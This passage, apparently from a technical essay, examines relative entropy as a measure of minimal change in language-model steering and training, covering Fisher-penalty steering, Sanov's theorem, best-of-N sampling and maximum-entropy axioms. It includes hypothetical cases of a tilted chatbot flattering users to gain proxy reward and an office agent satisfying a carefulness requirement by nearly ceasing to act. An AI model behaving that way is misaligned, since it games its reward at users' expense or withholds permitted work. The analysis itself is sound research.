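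This problem does not affect a language model that only writes text, because each token it chooses fully determines the next state. Tilting whole responses is then equivalent to penalizing token choices. They differ when a model works as an agent and its tools, users or web searches respond unpredictably. A penalty on the model's own tokens, combined with rewards from real runs, corresponds to Levine's repaired version. Training a model to imitate past runs, weighted by the exponential of their rewards, corresponds to the faulty one and teaches the model to copy risky choices that succeeded by luck.

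### Fisher information and the cost of a steering vector

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) applies path-integral control to a language model almost unchanged. At each position, its method, AISP, adds Gaussian noise to the pre-logits, the last internal vector before the layer that gives every possible token a score. The noise has variance σ² and an adjustable mean uₜ, which is the steering vector. AISP samples a batch of responses, weights them by the exponentials of their rewards, with a correction for the current means, and moves each mean to the weighted average of the noise. As in the control of a moving object, the relative entropy between the steered and unsteered noise is Σ|uₜ|²/(2σ²), so penalizing relative entropy penalizes the squared length of the steering vectors.

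That figure compares two distributions of noise, but developers care about the text. Passing the noise through the network cannot increase the relative entropy, so the figure is an upper limit on the change in the noisy model's output, though the limit may be very loose. A vector that raises every token's score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, while another of equal length may change which word is most likely.

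Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, therefore measure a steering vector by its effect on the token probabilities. Suppose it adds δᵢ to the score of token i. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each token's probability is multiplied by exp(δᵢ) and then normalized. The relative entropy of the new distribution from the old is exactly

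D = ∫₀¹ τ Var_τ(δ) dτ,

where Var_τ(δ) is the variance of the added scores when tokens are drawn from the distribution reached after a fraction τ of the steering. If the steering is slight, this variance hardly changes along the way, and D is approximately half of its initial value. In terms of the steering vector u, this is

D ≈ ½ uᵀFu,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly the token probabilities respond to a small push in each direction. Raising all scores equally has zero variance and costs nothing. For small changes, the direction of the relative entropy makes no difference either: *Token Utility for On-Policy Distillation via Local Trust-Region Optimization* (2026) derives the same quadratic for D(original‖changed).

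For large changes, the approximation can be far too high or far too low. Suppose steering adds 8 to the score of a token that the reference picks half the time. The token becomes almost certain, and the relative entropy is 0.69 nats, but the Fisher formula gives 8. If steering instead adds 8 to the score of a token with a reference probability of 1%, the probability rises to 97%. The relative entropy is then 4.3 nats, but the Fisher formula gives only 0.32 because it uses the variance from before steering, which was tiny. This underestimate is the dangerous error for anyone who uses the penalty to keep rare behavior rare.

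Most steering acts on layers earlier than the pre-logits. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) carries the Fisher matrix F back to such a layer using the Jacobian J, which describes how the final representation responds to small changes there. For a small steering vector u, the relative entropy between the original and steered outputs is then approximately ½ uᵀGu, with G = JᵀFJ. Among all vectors that raise the score of a chosen concept by a fixed amount, the one that minimizes this quantity is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q is the direction in which the score rises fastest. In practice G has no exact inverse, so the method first adds a small correction to it. This is the original principle of minimum relative entropy, restricted to small changes.

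Wang and colleagues tested the method on verb forms, for example by steering a model from "run" to "runs" or "running". They compared methods at equal success and measured the side effect as the relative entropy among all tokens except those verb forms. On GPT-2 Small, the side effect was typically 1.4 to 6.5 times smaller than with existing steering methods, depending on the method. On two models with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times smaller in the early and middle layers. Using plain length instead of G made the side effect 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 Small and 2.5 times as large on one of the larger models. These results support relative entropy for the first meaning of "conservative", a change that includes only what is required. They cover grammatical changes to the next word, which are very different from changes in an assistant's conduct.

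### Minimally invasive steering in practice

Entesari and colleagues built their penalty into MISVO, a method that searches for a separate set of steering vectors for each prompt. It starts with no steering, samples a batch of responses, and uses their rewards to estimate how to change each vector. It then subtracts the gradient of the Fisher penalty, which is the Fisher matrix times the vector. The software estimates this matrix once, from the unsteered responses in the first batch, and keeps it fixed. The true relative entropy is harder to use because steering one token also changes the text that follows, and estimates of that indirect effect are noisy.

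MISVO had the highest average reward in six of the seven tested combinations of four models and two tasks, including one tie. Another experiment measured how far several methods moved a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using 100 prompts from a collection of Reddit questions and 256 sampled responses per prompt.

| Method | Best reward found | Total length of steering vectors | Measured relative entropy (nats) |
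|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Plain length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward than unpenalized steering with less than a third of the relative entropy. Its vectors were only 28% shorter. By the quadratic formula, shortening alone would cut the relative entropy to about half, so the penalty seems to have changed the vectors' directions too. The plain length penalty kept the model very close to the reference but gave a lower reward than picking the best unsteered response.

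The direct KL penalty unexpectedly ended with two and a half times the relative entropy of the Fisher penalty, which approximates it. Noise in the KL penalty's gradient is a plausible reason, since developers have had trouble with KL estimates in training, but Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause. They tested each method at only one setting, and a different coefficient might have changed the order. The table is therefore evidence that the Fisher penalty was easier to optimize in this case, but it gives no reason to prefer Fisher information to relative entropy as a definition of change.

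The reward column also gives the reward for the best response found at any point in the search, while the relative entropy column is for the steering vectors at the end. For this task, the reward model that guided the search also graded the results, so a method that exploited its errors would have scored well.

Entesari and colleagues prove that, for responses of a fixed length, the gradient of their penalty approaches that of the full relative entropy as the steering vectors shrink. The error can grow with the square of the vectors' size, and they state that they give no guarantee for large interventions. A total of 47.5 nats over at most 512 tokens averages at least 0.09 nats per token. Even if that average is small, a few tokens could have very large changes, where the approximation is worst.

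The measured relative entropy has a gap of its own. The chain rule adds up next-token divergences over texts that the *steered* model writes. Entesari and colleagues add them up over texts that the *reference* model writes, so the measure misses most changes in which texts the model reaches. (How often a policy visits each state is part of its occupancy measure, which some rival measures of change compare directly.)

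Suppose steering raises the probability of an unusual opening word from 1% to 97%, which adds 4.3 nats of relative entropy. Suppose also that the steered model differs from the reference by another 50 nats over the rest of any response that opens with that word. The true relative entropy is about 53 nats. But only 1% of texts sampled from the reference begin with that word, so the expected measurement on those texts is 4.8 nats. With 16 sampled texts, there is an 85% chance that none begins with it, and the measurement then omits the 50 nats. The Fisher penalty has the same problem during the search, because its matrix is also computed from texts sampled from the reference.

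## Why do large deviations single out relative entropy?

Control theorists adopted relative entropy largely because it makes their equations easy to solve. Large deviations theory, a branch of probability, gives a better reason. It studies how unlikely it is for the average of many random samples to land far from its expected value, and relative entropy appears in the answer without anyone having chosen it as a measure of change.

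### Sanov's theorem

Suppose we draw n independent responses from a reference policy Q and record the share of draws that each response receives. Call this histogram P. In 1877 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how likely a given histogram is, and Balsubramani (2024), in *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, goes through the calculation. About exp(nH(P)) different sequences of draws have the histogram P, where H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y) is its entropy. Each of those sequences has probability exp(−n[H(P) + D(P‖Q)]). In the product of the two, the entropies cancel:

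Pr(histogram = P) ≈ exp(−n D(P‖Q)).

Now add a requirement, such as an average reward of at least 2, and let E be the set of histograms that meet it. With k possible responses there are at most (n+1)ᵏ histograms. That number grows far more slowly than the probabilities shrink, so for large n the histogram in E with the least relative entropy, together with its close neighbors, outweighs all the others. This is Sanov's theorem:

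(1/n) log Pr(histogram in E) → −min D(P‖Q), with the minimum over all P in E.

*The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes the standard example, from lectures the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave in 1962. Someone throws a die a very large number of times, and the average is 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Among the histograms with that average, the one with the least entropy relative to the fair die is a tilt of the fair die, with probabilities proportional to exp(0.371 × number of spots).

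| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Least relative entropy with average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The distribution in the table has a relative entropy of 0.178 nats per roll from the fair die. The chance that 1,000 fair rolls average 4.5 or more is therefore around e⁻¹⁷⁸, or 10⁻⁷⁷, apart from a comparatively small factor. Other histograms with the same average are much rarer. Rolls that are half fours and half fives also average 4.5, but their relative entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats. In 100 rolls, that histogram is about 10⁴⁰ times less likely than the table's.

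### The Gibbs conditioning principle

If a fair die does average 4.5 over a long run, what did any single roll look like? By the Gibbs conditioning principle, it looks like a draw from the second row of the table. In general, if many independent samples from Q happen to meet a requirement on their average, then

Pr(first sample = y | histogram in E) → P\*(y),

where P\* is the distribution in E with the least relative entropy from Q. The same holds for any fixed number of samples, which behave like independent draws from P\*.

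A loaded die with the tilted probabilities shows why. Its probability for any sequence of rolls is the fair die's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the total number of spots. Once we know the total, both dice therefore give the remaining sequences the same probabilities. The loaded die's expected average is 4.5, so learning that its rolls averaged 4.5 tells us almost nothing about any particular roll. Each roll still follows the loaded die's probabilities almost exactly, and the same must be true of the fair die when its rolls average 4.5.

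The number of samples does not have to be huge. In *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) consider a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and runs of tosses in which it happens to land heads about 80% of the time. They compare five tosses from such a run with five independent tosses of an 80% coin. The probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.21 for runs of 100 tosses, and by at most 0.05 for runs of 1,600. Most of this gap comes from the tolerance in "about 80%", which is 10 percentage points in the shorter runs. If the five tosses are instead compared with tosses of the coin of least relative entropy within that tolerance, the difference for runs of 100 is only 0.013.

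The new policy's output looks like the reference policy's output on the rare occasions when the reference policy meets the requirement by chance. This argument for minimum relative entropy does not start from a preference for relative entropy.

### How quickly an observer notices

The same exponent determines how quickly an observer can detect a change. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that relative entropy is the evidence an observer can expect from one response, and this evidence adds up over independent responses. If training has moved a policy by 0.01 nats per response, an observer who starts at even odds needs log(1000)/0.01, or about 690 responses, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the policy has changed.

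This figure is a geometric mean, and individual runs vary. For small changes, the variance of the log density ratio is about twice the relative entropy, so after 690 responses the odds lie between roughly 24 to 1 and 41,000 to 1 in two runs out of three. An unchanged policy would produce odds of 1,000 to 1 or more in at most one run in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the observer can compute every response's probability under both policies. Someone who only reads the responses would need many more of them.

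Polson and Zantedeschi connect this with Sanov's theorem through a formula. After n samples, Bayes' rule weights each candidate source by exp(−n D(histogram‖source)). When the samples come from the new policy, the histogram approaches that policy, and the reference policy's weight falls as exp(−n D(new‖reference)). This is also roughly the probability that the reference would produce such a histogram. The usual training penalty uses the divergence in the same direction, D(new‖reference).

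### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling can also improve a model's answers without training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The procedure doesn't use relative entropy, yet in practice it trades reward against relative entropy about as well as training with a KL penalty does. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) explains this using large deviations.

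Yang and colleagues assume that the reference draws each of a response's m tokens independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. By Boltzmann's calculation, a response then has a given token histogram with probability roughly exp(−mD), where D is the histogram's relative entropy to the reference. Among N = exp(mδ) responses, we can expect to find histograms with D up to about δ, but hardly any beyond that. The response that best-of-N selects therefore has a histogram close to the highest-reward one within δ nats of the reference, which is the solution under a KL budget. Yang and colleagues prove that the relative entropy per token between best-of-N and the optimum under the budget goes to zero as responses grow longer.

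In real text, each token depends on the tokens before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to Markov sources, in which each step depends on a limited stretch of preceding text. The exponent is again a relative entropy, now between transition probabilities and weighted by how often each state occurs. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, which rules out most reward models that judge a response as a whole.

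The required N is a greater obstacle. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response needs N = e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that under mild conditions the relative entropy of best-of-N from the reference is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. To reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for 24 tokens, a developer would need about 60,000 samples per prompt. Mroueh also bounds the difference between best-of-N and the tilted policy at finite N, for rewards between −M and M. This second bound grows roughly as exp(M/β) even in the best case, so it is useful only when the tilt is slight.

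The two methods can differ considerably for a single short answer. The chatbot from the earlier example gives a helpful answer (reward 1), a dull one (reward 0) or a flattering one (reward 3). The table compares the best of four samples with the tilted policy that has the same relative entropy.

| Policy | Helpful | Dull | Flattering | Average proxy reward | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
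| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| Tilted policy, β ≈ 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.41 |

The tilted policy gets more proxy reward, as the optimum must, but it does so by flattering users almost four times as often. Best-of-N can't multiply the probability of any response by more than N, and it would need N = 69 to flatter users half the time. It also picks the top-ranked response regardless of how large the reward is. When rewards are continuous and a response's reward is higher than those of a share F of the reference's responses, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability density by N × F^(N−1), while the tilted policy multiplies it by exp(reward/β)/Z. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the two agree exactly for a single draw only when log F rises linearly with the reward, up to a maximum.

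Yang and colleagues conjecture that in their setting the methods also agree on the probabilities of rare outcomes. This can't be true of unusually bad responses. For a reward slightly below the typical winner's, the expected number of samples above it grows exponentially with the length of the response. Best-of-N returns something worse only if there are no such samples, and the chance of that shrinks roughly doubly exponentially with length. The tilted policy draws only one sample, so its chance of a bad response shrinks only exponentially. Two policies can thus have almost the same relative entropy per token and typical output, but assign vastly different probabilities to rare events.

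A softer version of the method removes the discrepancy when N is large. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, show that the resulting policy converges to the tilted policy as N grows. They also prove that at every N its relative entropy from the reference is no larger than the tilted policy's, even if rewards have no upper limit. At β = 0.5 and N = 4, the softer version would flatter at most 4% of the chatbot's users, compared with 46% for the tilted policy.

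### When the conditioning principle fails

These results depend on assumptions about the samples and the requirement, and relative entropy loses its special role without them.

The argument assumes independent samples, which is reasonable for whole responses because software normally draws them independently. The assumption fails when earlier draws change later ones, as they would if a chatbot learned from its own recent replies. Similarly, in a Pólya urn, someone draws a colored ball and puts it back with extra balls of the same color, which makes that color more likely next time. *The Polya Urn* proves a conditioning principle for such draws, but the distribution it selects minimizes a divergence other than relative entropy.

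**A requirement on an average.** If every response must pass a test, no limit theorem is needed, because conditioning the reference policy on passing is exact for any number of samples, as *The concentration game* (2026) notes. Suppose instead that at least one response in a long run must be a poem. If the reference policy rarely produces poems, one response will usually be a poem and the others will look the same as before, so tilting every response toward poetry would misdescribe the run.

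A set of distributions is convex if every mixture of two acceptable distributions is also acceptable. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states the principle for convex sets in very general spaces, with an average of at least some value as an example. Grendar's *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types* examines what happens without convexity. Suppose a fair die's average must be either 4.5 or 2.5. Two distributions tie for the least relative entropy, and half of the lucky runs resemble each. If we don't know which kind of run a roll came from, the probabilities of one through six are 0.20, 0.16, 0.14, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. Rolls of a die built to match these probabilities would average 3.5, which fails the requirement. The same problem can arise if a chatbot's spelling must be either mostly British or mostly American.

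The reward must have a finite exponential moment under the reference, meaning that the average of exp(λ × reward) is finite for some λ above zero. Otherwise no tilted policy exists. Heavy-tailed rewards violate this condition. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions that when the average is high, one sample carries essentially the whole excess and the other n − 1 look like ordinary independent draws from the reference. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the contrast with light tails for two samples. When their sum is very large, light-tailed samples contribute about equally, while one heavy-tailed sample contributes nearly all of it.

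Suppose, for example, that a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so its average is 1.5. For 1,000 responses to average 2.5, their total reward must be 1,000 higher than expected. This most likely happens through one response with a reward of about 1,000, which has a probability of about one in a million. The principle of minimum relative entropy has no solution here. A policy can raise its average to 2.5 by occasionally giving responses with rewards above 1,000, at a relative entropy of about 0.008 nats. Using rewards above a million instead lowers the relative entropy to about 0.00002 nats, and higher thresholds lower it further, so there is no minimum. If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the true reward need not improve.

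A model with a limit on response length has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are never strictly heavy-tailed. But if they look heavy-tailed over the range that samples reach, the conditioning principle may apply only at sample sizes far too large to be practical.

### Is a designer's demand like a lucky run?

The most serious objection to applying the theorem here is that a developer who demands a higher average reward has not seen the reference policy achieve it by chance. This objection has two parts.

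First, people usually don't attribute a surprising average to luck. After 1,000 rolls with an average of 4.5, almost anyone would conclude that the die is loaded. Van Enk considers an observer who initially treats all loadings as equally likely and then updates by Bayes' rule. After a very long run, this observer's probabilities for the six faces on the next roll are 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.262 and 0.342, which are close but not equal to Jaynes's numbers. The observer's uncertainty about the die's true chance of a six is about 0.2 either way. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jos Uffink had both questioned Jaynes's step from an observed average to a constraint on probabilities, and in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. Polson and Zantedeschi show more generally that when some possible source already meets the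 requirement, a long run picks out such sources, and the tilt vanishes in the limit.

This part of the objection is weaker for language models than for dice, because the developer has the reference policy's weights and can compute its probabilities instead of having to infer them.

The second part is harder to answer, because a lucky run does not affect later draws. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that one more draw after the run, with no requirement on it, follows the original distribution. Taken literally, then, the lucky run describes a batch of past responses and gives no reason to change future ones. It fits practice only where developers filter the reference's output, for example by keeping the responses that pass a test and training the model to imitate them. Filtering whole batches by their average would be hopeless, since at 0.178 nats per response a developer would need around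 10⁷⁷ batches of 1,000 responses to find one that qualified.

The best reply is to keep the mathematics but drop the story about luck. Suppose an observer knows the reference policy and the requirement, but not which policy the developer has chosen to meet it. The observer tests for a change by comparing the reference with P\*, the policy of least relative entropy that meets the requirement. For the die, the log density ratio between the two is 0.371 times the number of spots, minus a constant, so its average depends only on the average number of spots. Any die that averages 4.5, even one that shows only fours and fives, therefore gives the observer an average of 0.178 nats of evidence per roll. Any die with that average other than P\* would give more evidence to an observer who knew its exact probabilities.

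Balsubramani presents the same reasoning as a game in which a forecaster tries to minimize the worst-case log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. For a uniform reference, the best forecast is the maximum-entropy distribution. With any other reference, the corresponding game measures the loss relative to the reference's own, and the best forecast is P\*. Nobody in the game has to be lucky, and the argument concerns future responses as much as past ones. (Other theorists derive the principle from axioms about consistent reasoning, which is a separate argument.)

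Minimum relative entropy therefore selects the policy that meets the requirement and is hardest to tell apart from the reference. This supports using it for the first meaning of "conservative", because any change beyond what the requirement demands would give an observer more evidence. But most developers are not trying to hide a change. A shop that tells every customer about its chatbot's new casual tone loses nothing if the change is obvious from the first reply. It may accept a more noticeable change of tone in return for a stricter limit on how often the chatbot reveals someone's address.

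## Do the axioms of maximum entropy settle the question?

Unlike the large-deviations argument, the axiomatic argument for minimum relative entropy does not depend on an observer who tries to detect the change. It starts from properties that any reasonable rule for revising probabilities should have, and proves that only one rule has all of them.

In 1957, Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. With k possible outcomes, the relative entropy of P from a uniform distribution is log k − H(P), so Jaynes's principle is minimum relative entropy with a uniform reference. *Why maximize entropy?* describes the motive as being as conservative as possible and drawing only the conclusions that the information requires. This does not explain why entropy is the right quantity to maximize. Shore and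 Johnson (1980) addressed that question in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* with axioms for how a rule should revise a prior given new information. The axioms were written for inference, but they also apply to behavior if we treat the prior as the reference policy and the new information as the developer's requirement.

### What the axioms demand of a change in behavior

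Suppose a chatbot opens its replies with "Hello" 60% of the time, "Hi" 39% and "Good day" 1%. Its owner wants "Good day" 11% of the time, so the combined share of the other two greetings must fall by 10 percentage points.

The uniqueness axiom requires that a reference and a requirement determine a single new policy. Measuring change by the total probability moved violates this axiom, because the total is 10 points no matter how the two greetings share the loss.

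Invariance to relabeling requires that the result not depend on the names or order of the responses, so the rule cannot treat a response differently because of what it means.

Independence of separate subsets means that a requirement about some responses must not change the proportions among the others. "Hello" and "Hi" should keep their ratio of 60 to 39, so their probabilities become about 54% and 35%. Minimizing the sum of squared differences would take 5 points from each, so "Hi" would lose a larger share of its probability than "Hello".

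The last axiom, independence of separate systems, concerns unrelated features. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's replies are casual and 10% contain an emoji, independently. The owner wants half of the replies to be casual and half to contain an emoji. The result should be the same whether the owner treats these as two problems or one, so the features should stay independent and a quarter of replies should have both.

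Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, show how such axioms narrow down the formula. Subset independence makes the measure of change a sum of separate terms, one for each response. If the result must also be invariant, and the policy must stay put when nobody asks for a change, the sum has the form Σ Q(y) Φ(P(y)/Q(y)) for some function Φ. When the requirement fixes the average of a reward r, the best policy satisfies

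Φ′(P(y)/Q(y)) = λ r(y) + α,

where λ and α are constants. Now take two independent features with density ratios ρ₁ and ρ₂. If they stay independent, the ratio for the whole reply is ρ₁ρ₂. With a requirement on each feature, the right-hand side becomes a term for the first feature plus a term for the second, so Φ′ must turn a product into a sum. Only a logarithm does this. Integrating gives Φ(ρ) = ρ log ρ, apart from constants that do not affect the choice, and the measure of change becomes Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

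Csiszár (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, worked out which rules weaker axioms allow. The basic axioms imply only that the rule minimizes some measure of distance from the reference. Adding one further axiom narrows the measure to an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the density ratio over the reference policy. Minimizing an f-divergence preserves the proportions among responses that the requirement does not distinguish. Adding a different axiom instead narrows the measure to a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. A developer who minimizes a Bregman divergence can raise a required average in stages, resetting the reference each time, and end with the same policy as in a single step. With three or more possible responses, relative entropy is essentially the only measure in both families. The sum of squared differences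 is a Bregman divergence but not an f-divergence, which is why it failed with the greetings.

### Uffink's objection

The derivation assumes that independence survives without anyone asking for it. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Consistency requires only that two independent systems get the same treatment separately and together. If we *know* that they are independent, we can impose that as a requirement of its own, and then a whole family of measures passes the test:

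[Σ P(y) (P(y)/Q(y))^η − 1] / [η(η + 1)].

When P and Q are both products over two systems, the sum splits into one factor for each system, so the best choice for one does not depend on the other. The formula becomes the usual D(new‖reference) as η approaches 0 and the forward divergence, D(reference‖new), as η approaches −1. If Uffink is right, the axioms do not even determine the direction in which to measure relative entropy.

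The members of the family produce different results when nobody imposes independence. Each of the following policies makes exactly half of the chatbot's replies casual and puts an emoji in exactly half of all replies.

| Measure minimized | Casual with emoji | Casual only | Emoji only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference policy) | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Relative entropy, D(new‖reference) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
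| Forward divergence, D(reference‖new) | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Family member with η = 1 | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |

Under the forward divergence, 82% of casual replies contain an emoji, compared with 18% under the measure with η = 1. Nothing in the reference policy or the two requirements links tone to emojis.

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, defend the wider family for inference. They argue that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none, and that in economics and ecology the parts of a system are often strongly correlated. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) likewise concludes that Shore and Johnson's axioms admit many more measures than people had thought. By contrast, Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, show that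 Rényi entropy, which updates probabilities in the same way as Uffink's family, violates both independence axioms. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes one more axiom, which leaves only Rényi entropy.

Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker consistency axiom but argue that a general rule must use the same η for every system, and that the value must be 0. Caticha's later review, *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), instead concedes that preserving independence is a deliberate design choice rather than a matter of consistency. The choice is to keep features of the prior unless there is evidence against them. Caticha also notes that the rival measures disagree with the law of large numbers when there are many independent subsystems, so part of the case for the axioms rests on the same mathematics as the Gibbs conditioning principle.

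Uffink's objection matters less for behavior than for inference. A scientist who assumes that two quantities are independent may be wrong about the world, whereas the chatbot's owner is choosing how the chatbot should behave. An owner who asked for more casual replies and more emojis would probably be annoyed if the two now hardly ever appeared together. Keeping them independent is part of changing only what is needed to meet the requirement, the first meaning of "conservative". But the owner might not share this preference. An owner who wants emojis only in casual replies has to add that to the requirement.

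### The Judy Benjamin problem

Subset independence protects the proportions within a group of responses, but not the group's total probability. Caticha points out that information about one group can change the probability of another, because all the probabilities must add up to one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen based a well-known objection on this in 1981.

Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. The map is divided into a red half and a blue half, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Her headquarters then radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. The radio then fails, so she learns nothing more. What probability should she now give to being in red territory?

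Most people answer that it is still 50%, because the message was only about where she would be *within* red territory. Minimum relative entropy gives 46.7%.

| Area | Before the message | Minimum relative entropy | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters Company | 0.250 | 0.351 | 0.375 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.250 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Blue, Headquarters Company | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
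| Blue, Second Company | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
| **Total red** | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| **Relative entropy (nats)** | 0 | 0.0633 | 0.0654 |

The chain rule explains the difference. Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 within red territory has a relative entropy of 0.131 nats, which is weighted by the probability of being in red territory. Lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.467 reduces this weighted term by 0.0043 nats and adds only 0.0021 nats for the change in the balance between red and blue. At the minimum, the odds of red are multiplied by exp(−0.131), or 0.88.

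Any odds other than 1 to 1 have the same effect, whichever area they favor. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, find this hard to accept. If Judy knew in advance that she would hear some message of this kind, should she become more confident of being in blue territory before hearing it? Ordinary conditioning never leads to this situation, because a prior probability is the average of the probabilities that the possible messages would produce, so they cannot all be lower than the prior.

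The intuitive answer also has a problem, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose headquarters says that if Judy is in red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This seems to rule out only one of the four areas. Conditioning then leaves three equally likely areas, two of them blue, so the probability of red falls to one third. Minimizing relative entropy gives the same result. The intuitive rule either contradicts conditioning here or makes the probability of red jump from one half to one third when near-certainty becomes certainty. Van Fraassen considered this a decisive argument against the intuitive rule.

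Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by treating the message as a fact about what headquarters believes. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities that headquarters might assign to the four areas, then conditions on its probability for the Headquarters Company area, given red, being within a tiny margin of 3/4. Under her uniform distribution, this is independent of how likely headquarters thinks blue is. If she trusts headquarters and adopts the average of the beliefs it might have, her probability of red stays at one half, whatever the odds in the message. On this reading, even a message of near-certainty is evidence only of what headquarters believes and does not exclude an area, so Williams's argument does not apply.

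Grove and Halpern acknowledge that this result depends on details the story leaves out. For example, they assume that headquarters would always have sent a message of this form. If headquarters would have mentioned the red areas only when it suspected Judy was in one of them, the message would be evidence that she was in a red area. Lukits (2014) disagrees with their verdict, arguing that an intuitive approach to the problem supports the maximum entropy answer and that critics apply independence assumptions improperly.

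### When the principle agrees with conditioning

In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern examine the general question of when a simple calculation, which conditions only on the fact learned, gives the same answer as a full one, which also accounts for how that fact came to be learned. They begin with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The remaining door that the contestant did not pick has the car two times out of three. The simple calculation conditions only on "the car is not behind the opened door" and gives one half, because it ignores how the host chooses which door to open. The full calculation conditions on what the host did, taking into account what the host would have done for each possible location of the car.

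If the message is that some event is true, minimum relative entropy agrees with the full calculation when the message was equally likely in every situation where the event holds. If the message gives new probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive cases that cover everything, minimum relative entropy reduces to Jeffrey conditioning, which gives each case its new probability and keeps the old proportions within it. This matches the full calculation under a similar but more demanding condition.

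Minimum relative entropy and conditioning almost never agree when the message gives probabilities for two overlapping events, such as "casual" and "contains an emoji". Grünwald and Halpern prove that if there are two possible messages, each with its own pair of probabilities, minimum relative entropy cannot match conditioning for both unless each message is equivalent to a case of Jeffrey conditioning. In these exceptions, which are vanishingly rare, adjusting one probability already corrects the other. Grünwald and Halpern also report an earlier proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that, for messages like Judy's and under very weak conditions, conditioning in a larger space of possibilities cannot give the minimum relative entropy answer.

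The important exception is an observed average over many samples, for which maximum entropy and conditioning nearly agree, by the Gibbs conditioning principle. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* stresses that whether the two conflict depends on how we translate data into constraints.

These results undercut one justification a developer might give for using relative entropy, because minimizing it does not in general lead to the conclusion a careful Bayesian would reach. They do not show that it chooses bad policies. Judy is somewhere on the map, so a probability of 0.467 can be better or worse supported by her evidence. But a developer's demand for more careful behavior is not evidence about how often an agent should act, so the developer can only ask whether the resulting policy is the one they wanted.

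### An agent that becomes careful by ceasing to act

Suppose an office agent handles requests to tidy shared folders. Half the time it deletes files, and half the time it leaves the folder alone. Only 1% of its deletions are careful, meaning that it makes a backup first. The developer now requires 99% of deletions to be careful.

This is Judy's problem with more extreme numbers. Changing the share of careful deletions from 1% to 99% has a relative entropy of 0.98 × log 99, or 4.5 nats, which adds to the total only when the agent deletes something. Minimizing the total therefore multiplies the odds of deleting by exp(−4.5), or 0.011, and the agent deletes files in 1.1% of cases.

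| Policy | Careful deletion | Careless deletion | No deletion | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% | 0 |
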